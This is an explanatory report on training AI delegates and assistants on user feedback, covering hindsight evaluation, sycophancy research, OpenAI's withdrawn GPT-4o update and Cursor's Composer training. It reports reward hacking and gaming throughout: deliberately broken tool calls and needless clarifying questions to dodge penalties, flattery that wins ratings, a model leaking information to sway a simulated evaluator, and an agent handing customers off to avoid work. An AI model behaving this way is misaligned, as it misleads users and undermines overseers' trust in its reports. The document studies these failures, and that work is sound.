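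An inaccurate simulation can still reward bad advice. Above about 71%, training would favour the false claim. At 80%, for example, the misled buyer would gain $12 on average in the simulation. Errors that don't depend on what the delegate says give it no reason to exaggerate to sway the evaluator, but it may still gain by persuading the buyer to make a purchase that the simulation wrongly favours.

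In the shop, a weak simulator was good enough. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the Llama-2 chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model lowered true utility after reinforcement learning from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 produced by immediate judgements. But the simulator only had to determine whether a product had one feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture outcomes that develop over several stages, such as the course of a tenancy.

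### When the delegate can influence the simulation

The method depends on keeping the delegate's claims from influencing the simulated facts. If the simulator is given the claim that the battery lasts all day and weights it as heavily as the buyer does, it will generate a good battery 95% of the time. The misled buyer then gains $33 on average in the simulation, the same as the foresight value. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

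This is harder for a delegate than for a shop chatbot, because the delegate may be the only one who has dealt with the seller. The developer could give the simulator the original advertisement and the seller's messages instead of the delegate's summary. The delegate would still influence what the messages contain, since the seller may not mention the battery unless the delegate asks about it.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found a related problem when they rewarded a model for the simulated results of its first step. The model learned to pass on information it was supposed to leave out, in a form that affected the simulated decision. They conclude that an overseer should reward a step for seeming likely to work, without looking at what it led to.

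This is close to the opposite of what Liang and colleagues recommend, because the two groups are trying to prevent different failures. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned about capable systems that use one step to set up an undeserved reward at a later one. They accept that their method doesn't stop a model from pleasing its overseer with a single flattering answer, which is the failure hindsight is meant to correct. They also think current systems probably don't need their method. For a delegate that recommends a purchase, overselling seems the more immediate danger. Setting up undeserved rewards may become a greater concern for delegates that manage long negotiations and can influence the evidence about their outcomes.

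### The better deal that nobody mentioned

In hindsight, a principal can see how the chosen deal turned out, but usually not what else was available. After a year, the laptop buyer will know how well the battery lasts but still won't know that the seller would have taken $380.

In one example from the shop experiments, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770, but a chatbot trained on hindsight judgements told the customer that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it. It would have arrived with adjustable racks, so the customer would not have learned from the outcome that they could have saved $180.

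Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of what they call partial hindsight, in which the evaluator learns only some of the facts. They also trained chatbots with full hindsight, which aligned satisfaction with true utility. Full hindsight is possible in a simulated shop, where the researchers know every product, but seldom in a real negotiation.

Hindsight ratings are also less informative when no deal happens. In the study with 200 people, those who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. Such ratings would correct a delegate that recommended a bad purchase but not one that talked its principal out of a good one, so training on them could make a delegate too cautious. A developer could reduce both problems by combining hindsight ratings with measured results, such as the price paid compared with other offers.

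### Waiting for the real outcome

Real hindsight avoids the simulator's errors, but the developer has to decide how long to wait. Assuming that people correctly observe what has happened so far, Liang and colleagues derive a limit on the error from stopping early. If each period's benefits count γ times as much as the previous period's, then after N periods the estimated difference between two delegates is off by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ) times the range of possible benefits in one period. With γ = 0.9, this multiplier falls from 9 at the start to about 1.1 after 20 periods and 0.05 after 50.

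Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried collecting later ratings from people using ordinary chatbots. Eight participants installed a browser extension that prompted them to rate a conversation, then to rate it again when a related email appeared. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of about 44 hours between the two. Participants changed their trust rating in 40 cases and lowered it in 32 of them (p = 0.045).

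This is consistent with early ratings being too high, but the evidence is weak. Most of the conversations were about homework, and a related email doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice. The researchers also can't rule out hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome judge earlier advice as if that outcome had been obvious. Such bias could lower a delegate's rating for a sensible purchase that happened to go wrong.

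Another difficulty is deciding how much of a later outcome to credit to the delegate. As *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out, the success of a job application depends on many things besides the advice an applicant gets, so the applicant may not be able to trace a failure to the assistant.

A randomised trial shows why a comparison group helps. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tracked 2,302 people in the UK who had talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, this group's well-being was no better than that of people who had discussed hobbies. Without the hobbies group, a developer could have credited the advice with any improvement that would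 have happened anyway.

Later ratings also can't correct mistakes that people never discover. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was well below average in conversations that showed the user had acted on Claude's advice against their own values or judgement, often with signs of regret. For example, some users had sent a message that Claude drafted for them and wished they hadn't.

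Conversations that showed the user had adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. This is a correlation, and each rating covered a whole conversation. But most users who had acted on such a belief still held it, so they might well have given another thumbs-up if asked again a week later.

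## When principals prefer to be agreed with

A principal may have all the information needed to judge a deal and still prefer a delegate that agrees with them. Suppose someone asks a delegate to sell a used laptop for $600, and the delegate shows them listings for similar laptops that recently sold for about $450. It can then say that $600 is unrealistic, or that it is fair for such a well-kept laptop. The second answer is more pleasant to hear and may earn a better rating, even though the principal has seen the listings.

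Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A delegate can do this without hiding anything, so letting the principal see more of its work would not necessarily help.

### Mistakes and tastes

A sycophantic delegate may go along with its principal's unrealistic asking price. It may also endorse a poor strategy, such as telling buyers at the start that the principal must sell by Friday. If the principal overrules its advice and takes a bad offer, the delegate may praise their judgement, which could encourage them to do the same next time.

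Most of the time, a delegate should do what its principal wants. If a buyer wants to pay $30 extra for a silver laptop because they like the colour, the delegate should buy it. If they want it because they believe silver laptops run faster, the delegate should correct them before buying. It can still obey if they insist, so avoiding sycophancy doesn't require overruling the principal. If the buyer gives the purchase five stars in both cases, a reward model given only the instruction and the rating can't tell them apart.

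### Prendergast's yes-men

Economists studied the same problem in employees. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective evaluation.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model. A manager needs to estimate some quantity and has a rough idea of it. A worker can produce a better estimate by working harder. If nobody will learn the true value, the manager can only compare the worker's estimate with their own and pay more when the two are close. This rewards effort, because careful work brings the worker's estimate closer to the truth and therefore, on average, closer to the manager's. But it also rewards finding out what the manager thinks.

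Some invented numbers show how far this can shift a report. A worker researches a laptop's resale price and arrives at $500, with a typical error (standard deviation) of $60. The manager's own estimate has a typical error of $80. The worker has heard that it is about $600, and this rumour has a typical error of $50. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and pay falls with the square of the gap between the two estimates, the best-paid report is

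(1 − w) × $500 + w × $600, where w = (60² + 80²) / (60² + 80² + 50²) = 0.8

The worker therefore reports $580. An honest worker would also move somewhat towards the manager's opinion, since the manager knows something about laptops, but the most accurate estimate is only $529. If the worker knew the manager's opinion exactly, w would be 1, and the worker would just repeat that opinion. Principals usually put their delegates in this position by naming the price they have in mind.

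Stronger incentives make this worse. Suppose the worker also dislikes misreporting, and that the dislike grows with the square of the distance from $529. If pay has weight k and honesty has weight c, the worker reports (k × $580 + c × $529) / (k + c). On a flat salary, k is zero and the worker reports $529. The report rises to $563 when k is twice c, and to $575 when k is nine times c. In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the starting model acts somewhat like the worker's dislike of misreporting.

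A flat salary keeps the worker honest but gives them no reason to do the research. Prendergast concludes that firms may still do best without incentive pay. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, similarly find that firms will make pay less sensitive to performance when supervisors have favourites.

Other economists dispute that the trade-off is unavoidable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a well-designed contract can produce both effort and honesty. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, find that employees competing for promotion become yes-men when the supervisor's initial opinion is strong and little information arrives later, and that a firm may respond by strengthening the incentives. A delegate's principal gets some later information. If the laptop attracts no buyers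 at $600, the principal has a reason to reconsider the price, whatever the delegate said.

Overcoming Bias also points out that the manager in this model should hide their opinion until the worker has reported, whereas real managers with yes-men tend to announce theirs. A principal could withhold their own opinion by asking what the laptop is worth before suggesting a price.

### Agreement in human preference data

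Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in data used to train chatbots. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's ratings for helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which answer people had preferred. The model was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

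Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether an answer would win. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can amplify even a small preference.

In a harder test, the researchers used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they generated a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, then used the reward model that trained Claude 2 to compare it with a truthful answer. The reward model scored the agreeing answer higher than a brief correction 95% of the time, partly because the brief correction gave no explanation. When the correction included one, the reward model usually scored the truthful answer higher, but it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time on the most difficult misconceptions.

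Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not necessarily hold those misconceptions themselves, unlike a principal who rates advice on their own asking price.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary answers, the chosen answers agreed less with users' wrong suggestions and repeated fewer of their mistakes. But as Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, it repeated more of users' mistakes, and its comments on a piece of writing depended more on whether the user said they liked it. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be the only cause.

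### Advice that takes the user's side

Most studies of sycophancy examine what models write. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five main ways of measuring it and criticise the field for not testing how people perceive it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this while contradicting the user, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

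They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Their main figure is that the models did so 49% more often than people. This appears to be an average of three gaps in percentage points:

- On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher, or about 87%.
- On 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author in 51% of cases.
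- On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

For the first and third sets, the rates leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor disapproved. A typical model took a clear position on only about 29% of the advice requests and 22% of the harmful statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one harmful statement in ten. The Reddit comparison has a different weakness, because the researchers chose only posts that the community had condemned. This set the human rate at 0% and meant that any disagreement with the community counted as excessive affirmation. In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the human answers came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional columnists, who may be franker than most people. The Reddit result still held when paid crowdworkers gave the verdicts.

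The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. One of these also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether people thought it came from an AI or a human. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophantic advice, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

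| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Intention to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

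The letters participants wrote to the other person showed a similar difference. Of those who received critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic advice.

These results matter for delegates because participants gave higher ratings to the adviser that took their side even though they had read all the advice and, in the live chat, knew far more about the conflict than the model did. Knowing that the advice came from an AI made people trust it less but didn't make them less susceptible to it. Many participants described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", so a principal may sincerely believe they are rewarding good judgement.

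The experiments had no neutral adviser, so they can't distinguish liking agreement from disliking criticism. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The study also measured what people intended to do, not what happened to their relationships. A delegate's principal might like flattery less after losing money because of it.

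The first part of the study included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, which are older than the GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 models in the negotiation experiments described earlier. The 49% figure is therefore a poor guide to current delegates. However, GPT-5.6 still endorsed some posters' one-sided accounts in the study by Chi and colleagues.

### Where the tendency begins

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of openly available models, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. Most had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first.

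The researchers measured separately how strongly a suggestion moves a model and how strongly the model favored its original answer. The lead is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A push of 2 reverses an answer with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 3. Post-training made leads about two to twenty times larger. A finished assistant may therefore change its answers less often than its base model while giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

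Every base model already gave some weight to a claim placed before the question, and more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Much of this may be priming, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor saying it was correct. A principal who mentions $600 in passing might influence a delegate's valuation in the same way.

Models mostly began giving in to objections later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models usually kept a correct answer. Finished assistants gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. If the user instead suggested a wrong answer after the model had answered, the later versions switched to it in 61–100% of cases overall, compared with 12–52% when the user suggested it before asking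 the question.

Preference training affected sycophancy differently in different model families. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave in most after learning to imitate example conversations, and preference training then made them give in less. In the OLMo 2 family, models gave in more after each stage of training. A developer who removes ratings from training could therefore still end up with a sycophantic delegate.

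Fixing one form of sycophancy may also leave others in place. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds in 948 situations involving social pressure. A text-only classifier identified the kind correctly 57.8% of the time, but the three kinds were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from its 14th layer onwards.

### Does deference lead to worse deals?

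No published experiment seems to test directly whether a delegate's sycophancy costs its principal money. One could give principals an inflated idea of what the laptop they are selling is worth, then compare the results of delegates that accept that valuation with those of delegates that object to it.

The closest evidence shows that listening to a principal can help. In negotiations run by Pan and colleagues, payouts rose when a principal took part. Delegates with a principal also bargained harder, making an average of 5.0 offers instead of 2.9 and usually conceding less each time. They presented a flexible preference as a firm limit in 17.35% of games, compared with 2.92% without a principal. One principal described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the delegate told the counterparty it was non-negotiable.

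The gains were not universal. Claude Sonnet 5 earned 22.9% less in a service contract negotiation when a principal took part, although the experiment doesn't show whether deference was the reason.

These simulated principals had accurate information about their own preferences, so delegates had good reason to follow them. If a principal were mistaken, the same firmness could hurt them, because both sides got nothing if they failed to agree in time. If no buyer will pay more than $500 for the laptop, a delegate that insists on $600 will not sell it, and the principal may still rate the delegate well for standing firm.

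## Two companies that trained on live user feedback

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated users, paid raters or volunteers. OpenAI and Cursor have published accounts of training models on feedback from people using their products for their own purposes. OpenAI withdrew its update within days. Cursor reports gains and two tricks its model learned. Neither product bargains with a counterparty, but Cursor's coding agent, Composer, acts for its user by changing files and running commands.

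### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI usually tested many small changes to the model separately, then combined them into one update. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

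The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In OpenAI's A/B test, which gave different versions of the product to different groups of users, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts and released the update.

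The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also measured side-by-side preferences and usage. If users rated flattery highly in the training data, they would probably do so in the test as well.

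### How much the ratings were to blame

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment. It reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, and gave no figures for sycophancy before and after the update. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

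Changes that look harmless separately can cause problems together. In an invented example, the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 0.7 points higher. With 80% of the weight on the primary reward and 20% on thumbs, the honest reply scores 0.10 points higher overall. The developer then adds a third signal, which scores both replies equally, and moves 40% of the weight to it from the primary reward, which puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.02 points. Without the thumbs reward, the third signal could not have reversed the order.

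Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the episode as reward hacking, in which the system learned to please users in the moment instead of helping them. That is plausible, but OpenAI's evidence doesn't establish it. Sycophancy may also have sources other than ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that the largest increase in sycophancy generally came when models learned to imitate example answers.

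OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and block updates over problems such as deception even when A/B tests looked good. A shorter OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Like the delayed ratings discussed above, long-term satisfaction would still miss mistakes that people never discover.

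### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version, including on tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The short cycle lets each version learn mainly from its own behaviour. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older version's behaviour would make a habit more likely to grow past the point where it helps.

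In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. Response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. Like OpenAI's test, these measured reactions close to the ones that training rewarded, so they are good evidence that users reacted better but weaker evidence that the code improved.

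### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns nothing because it is left out of the training data. Training makes failed attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all responses add up to one, broken calls can then become more common without earning a reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If each one loses a point, an attempt with even a small chance of success has a better average score.

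The other trick was to ask needless questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Jackson and colleagues explain that the incentive to do this never reversed because of a quirk in the reward. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but have not published the formula.

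Both tricks let the model avoid a likely penalty. The broken calls were easier to fix because a deliberately broken call is never useful, so Cursor could penalise every one. But questions are often the right response to an unclear request, and penalising all of them would encourage the model to edit too eagerly. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Cursor test for overeager editing, which evaluates how the model responds when it is asked a question and should leave the code alone.

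A delegate could learn the same habit if its developer collected ratings only after completed purchases. Whenever a laptop seller looked difficult, the delegate could ask its principal another question about screen sizes instead of completing a poor deal and getting a poor rating for it.

Training on Meta's hearts had the opposite effect on questions. Han and colleagues found that the versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. This fits the increase in goodbyes described earlier, where the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version that weighted hearts most heavily.

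Cursor could fix its problems by changing how it counted examples and edits. OpenAI had a harder problem, because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempt to cheat shows developers a problem they can fix.

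Live training avoids another weakness of simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads Cursor's research on Composer 2, says models can sometimes tell when they are in a fake environment and will try tricks there to get a better reward. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) similarly argues that direct user feedback is less open to gaming than a reward model. In one live comparison of its recommendation system, watch time rose by 0.61% with direct feedback and 0.54% with a reward model. The difference is small, and more watch time doesn't necessarily mean people were better off.

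Cursor's own examples only partly support its argument. It caught the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and doesn't mention any user complaints. Its staff also caught bad habits while training Composer 2 in simulation, such as leaving long reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal, and they sometimes added rewards to correct them.

The GPT-4o episode gives the argument more support. OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem, and the small group of real users in the A/B test approved of the model. OpenAI recognised the problem after two days of monitoring how people used the released model and what they said about it.

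Users can't report errors they don't notice. Suppose 10% of a coding model's edits contain an error, and users notice and remove half of these faulty edits. They keep 95% of all edits. A later version makes errors in 12% of its edits, but users notice and remove only a quarter of the faulty ones. They now keep 97% of all edits, an increase of about 2.1%, which is close to the gain Cursor reported. Yet the share of all edits with an unnoticed error has risen from 5% to 9%.

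There is no evidence that this happened to Composer, and Cursor's tests before each release should catch some hidden faults. But the rate of kept edits alone could not rule this out. In the programming experiment described earlier, training did make wrong programs harder for human evaluators to spot. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but it doesn't capture that when faults go unnoticed.

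Users also change how they use a product. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can score better by leading users to send it requests it handles well, without getting better at handling any request. If a delegate is bad at pursuing refunds, its principals may stop asking it to, and its average rating will rise. Adaptation can also hide progress, because people may need time to discover what a better model can do.

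### What a kept edit shows

A thumbs-up takes little effort and may record only a first impression. Someone who keeps an edit usually has to run the program and build on it, which gives them a chance to notice a serious fault. Whether a user keeps an edit is therefore closer to a measure of outcomes than a thumbs-up is.

A user's decision to keep an edit is still a judgement. People may keep code they haven't read, or delete good code because their plans have changed. Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may not come to light for months, so keeping the edit is weak evidence that it is secure.

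Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours to judge a complete result. It expects this feedback to be rarer but clearer. The feedback will also be harder to learn from, because each judgment covers many more steps. Cursor says a single training task for its later model, Composer 2.5, can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it hard to tell which steps were responsible for the result.

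### Shopping and customer service

In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logs from a shopping agent on the Chinese site JD.com. They first rewarded it for giving a high rank to the product the customer eventually bought. They then trained it on customers' follow-up messages, such as complaints and corrections. The model ranked the purchased product first in 42% of test sessions, up from 27%. The tests used past sessions, so no customer reacted to the new recommendations. A purchase also doesn't show that the customer got the best product available.

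In one of their examples, a customer wanted only outfits that could arrive the same day, and the original agent offered some that would arrive the next day. The retrained model acknowledged the deadline, mentioned 30-minute delivery and recommended outfits from two of the same brands. An AI judge counted the problem as solved, but the published example doesn't show that those outfits could arrive that day.

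Other developers use satisfaction mainly to test a model. *E-GenRM* (2026) describes training the shopping agent on Taobao, another Chinese site, with a specialised reward model. In a 14-day A/B test, the share of satisfied users rose by 2.33 percentage points (p = 0.008). The training reward came from a separate model, so this test was a more independent check than OpenAI's, which used thumbs ratings for both training and testing.

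*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for the food-delivery business of Meituan, a Chinese company. Low satisfaction prompts a closer look at a conversation but is never treated as proof of a failure. An outside AI model examines the conversation and order records, and an independent review must confirm any failure. A further step checks whether the agent or something else, such as a broken tool, caused the failure, and only the agent's mistakes become training examples.

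Over five rounds, the rate of confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. User satisfaction went from 4.6 percentage points below that of the GPT-5.4 system the agent was replacing to 1.7 points above. Approval and measured quality improved together, although the failure rate depends on AI inspectors and leaves out cases they couldn't confirm. The researchers also tried training the agent to prefer corrected decisions over its mistakes. It then began avoiding the work, as Composer had with its needless questions, by handing customers to human staff immediately, and it passed only 15.1% of simulated cases.

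In customer service, the agent's principal is the company, but the customer gives the rating. A customer might give five stars for a refund that the company didn't owe.

Some companies count resolved cases instead. According to VentureBeat, the software company Intercom trained its customer-service model on whether real cases were resolved. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) reports that one large client's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% when it switched to the model. These figures come from Intercom, which sells the product, and their meaning depends on what counts as resolved. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which describes another customer-support agent, notes that a conversation can close without solving the customer's problem, so the agent's developers also track how often customers have to come back.

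## Rewarding measured outcomes instead

An outcome reward depends on the result, such as the price paid or the requirements met, and not on the principal's opinion. Intercom's count of resolved cases is a simple example. A delegate that negotiates needs a finer measure, because two completed deals can differ greatly in value to the principal.

### From preferences to a score

To build such a reward, the developer first asks the principal for the worst acceptable price, any fixed requirements, and how much the principal would pay for each extra. The developer then turns the answers into a utility function, a formula that gives every possible deal a number. For a buyer who cares only about price, utility is the surplus, so the $460 laptop is worth $40 and a failed negotiation scores zero. If the buyer has other priorities, the formula adds their dollar value to the surplus. For example, if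 the buyer values each additional hour of battery life at $10, a $460 laptop with three more hours is worth $70, compared with $60 for a $440 laptop without them.

The developer can reward the surplus in dollars or divide it by the surplus that was available. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, divide by the whole range between the two sides' limits, as Microsoft does, so the laptop delegate again scores one third. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, which presents SovereignNegotiation-Bench, uses

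(v − r) / (v\* − r)

where v is the value of the deal, r is the worst value the principal would accept, and v\* is the best value a delegate could reach without breaching its duties. If a good delegate could have bought the laptop for $420, the attainable surplus was $80 and this delegate captured half of it.

| Measure | $460, plain report | $460, embellished report | $420, plain report |
|---|---|---|---|
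| Approval rating | 3 stars | 5 stars | 5 stars |
| Surplus | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Share of the whole range | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Share of attainable surplus | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The report affects only the top row, which changes what training favours. In the earlier example, training on ratings at β = 4 raised the $420 deals from 5% to 14% of attempts and the embellished reports from 20% to 57%. Training on the share of attainable surplus at the same β raises the $420 deals to 28% and lowers the embellished reports to 15%. The average surplus reaches $51 instead of $46.

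The delegate writes fewer embellished reports only because it makes fewer $460 purchases. It embellishes 21% of its reports on those purchases both before and after training. An outcome reward removes the incentive to write false reports without adding one for honesty.

Calculating the share of the whole range requires the seller's limit, which a developer knows in a simulation but seldom in a real market. Some training methods can work without that limit. Huang and colleagues' *Loyal Agents* uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model produces several responses to the same prompt and each is scored by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Three purchases at $460, $440 and $420 would score −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The scores are the same whether the reward is measured in dollars or as a share of the range, because dividing every reward in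 the group by the same number doesn't change them. But the developer would need several attempts with the same seller, and a real seller has only one laptop to sell.

### A reward for keeping secrets

A price shows what the delegate achieved, but not what it gave away in the process. Huang and colleagues trained delegates with a reward that covers both. In these tasks, the delegate bargains, pursues a complaint or applies for something, and it holds private facts that the counterparty could exploit. The reward for each reply is

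reward = U − 0.5 × L

U is progress on the task, scored as 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. L is the share of the private facts that the counterparty could work out from the reply, with the most damaging facts counting three times as much as the least damaging.

Suppose the laptop buyer has three secrets: the $500 limit (weight 3), a deadline on Friday (weight 2) and a broken old laptop (weight 1). A reply that makes good progress but reveals the limit has U = 0.67 and L = 3/6, so it earns 0.42. Without the leak, it would earn 0.67. An evasive reply that reveals no secrets and makes little progress earns 0.33, less than the leaky reply does.

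Other tasks tested whether the delegate could resist manipulation. It had to choose a product, an investment or a conclusion after reading material that included tricks such as fake reviews and invented endorsements. The reward was

reward = −1 + 1.5 × D + 0.5 × F

D is 1 if the delegate picks the option that the genuine evidence supports, and 0 otherwise. F is how well that evidence supports the delegate's reasons, on average. A right choice scores between 0.5 and 1, and a wrong one between −1 and −0.5, so well-supported reasons can't make up for a wrong choice.

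The table shows the results before and after training on both kinds of task.

| Model | Leakage | Task utility | Right choices | Supported reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% → 19% | 52% → 60% | 54% → 66% | 62% → 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% → 6% | 58% → 63% | 59% → 71% | 71% → 99% |
| Marin-8B | 57% → 13% | 51% → 62% | 52% → 80% | 46% → 95% |

Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model without this training, leaked 11% and made the right choice 88% of the time. The small trained models came close to it at protecting secrets, but less close at resisting manipulation.

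Of the parts of these rewards, only D comes from a mechanical check, in which a program compares the delegate's choice with an answer fixed in advance. To measure leakage, one language model guesses the private facts from the reply, and another compares the guesses with the real facts. A language model judge also scores task utility and the support for each reason. Task utility in this experiment is therefore a score the judge gives to a single reply, not the price of a finished deal. Unlike a principal, the judge has the private facts and instructions on what to look for, but a delegate could still learn to write replies that the judge overrates.

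Huang and colleagues checked the judge against four human annotators on 120 examples. The correlation was 0.93 for supported reasons, 0.78 for leakage and 0.74 for task utility (progress on the task). A judge from another developer ranked the models in the same order. Both checks suggest the gains are real, though the task utility score is the least certain.

The gain in supported reasons arose partly because F is an average, so a delegate can raise it by leaving out its weaker reasons. After training, 15–23% of replies gave only one reason. F still improved when only right choices were counted, so the delegates had also become better at selecting evidence.

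Neither formula rewards honesty towards the counterparty, so a delegate could protect the $500 limit by claiming it was $430. Huang and colleagues looked for this in 500 replies from each model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, with similar rates before and after training. In these tasks, the delegates learned to withhold information but did not lie more often.

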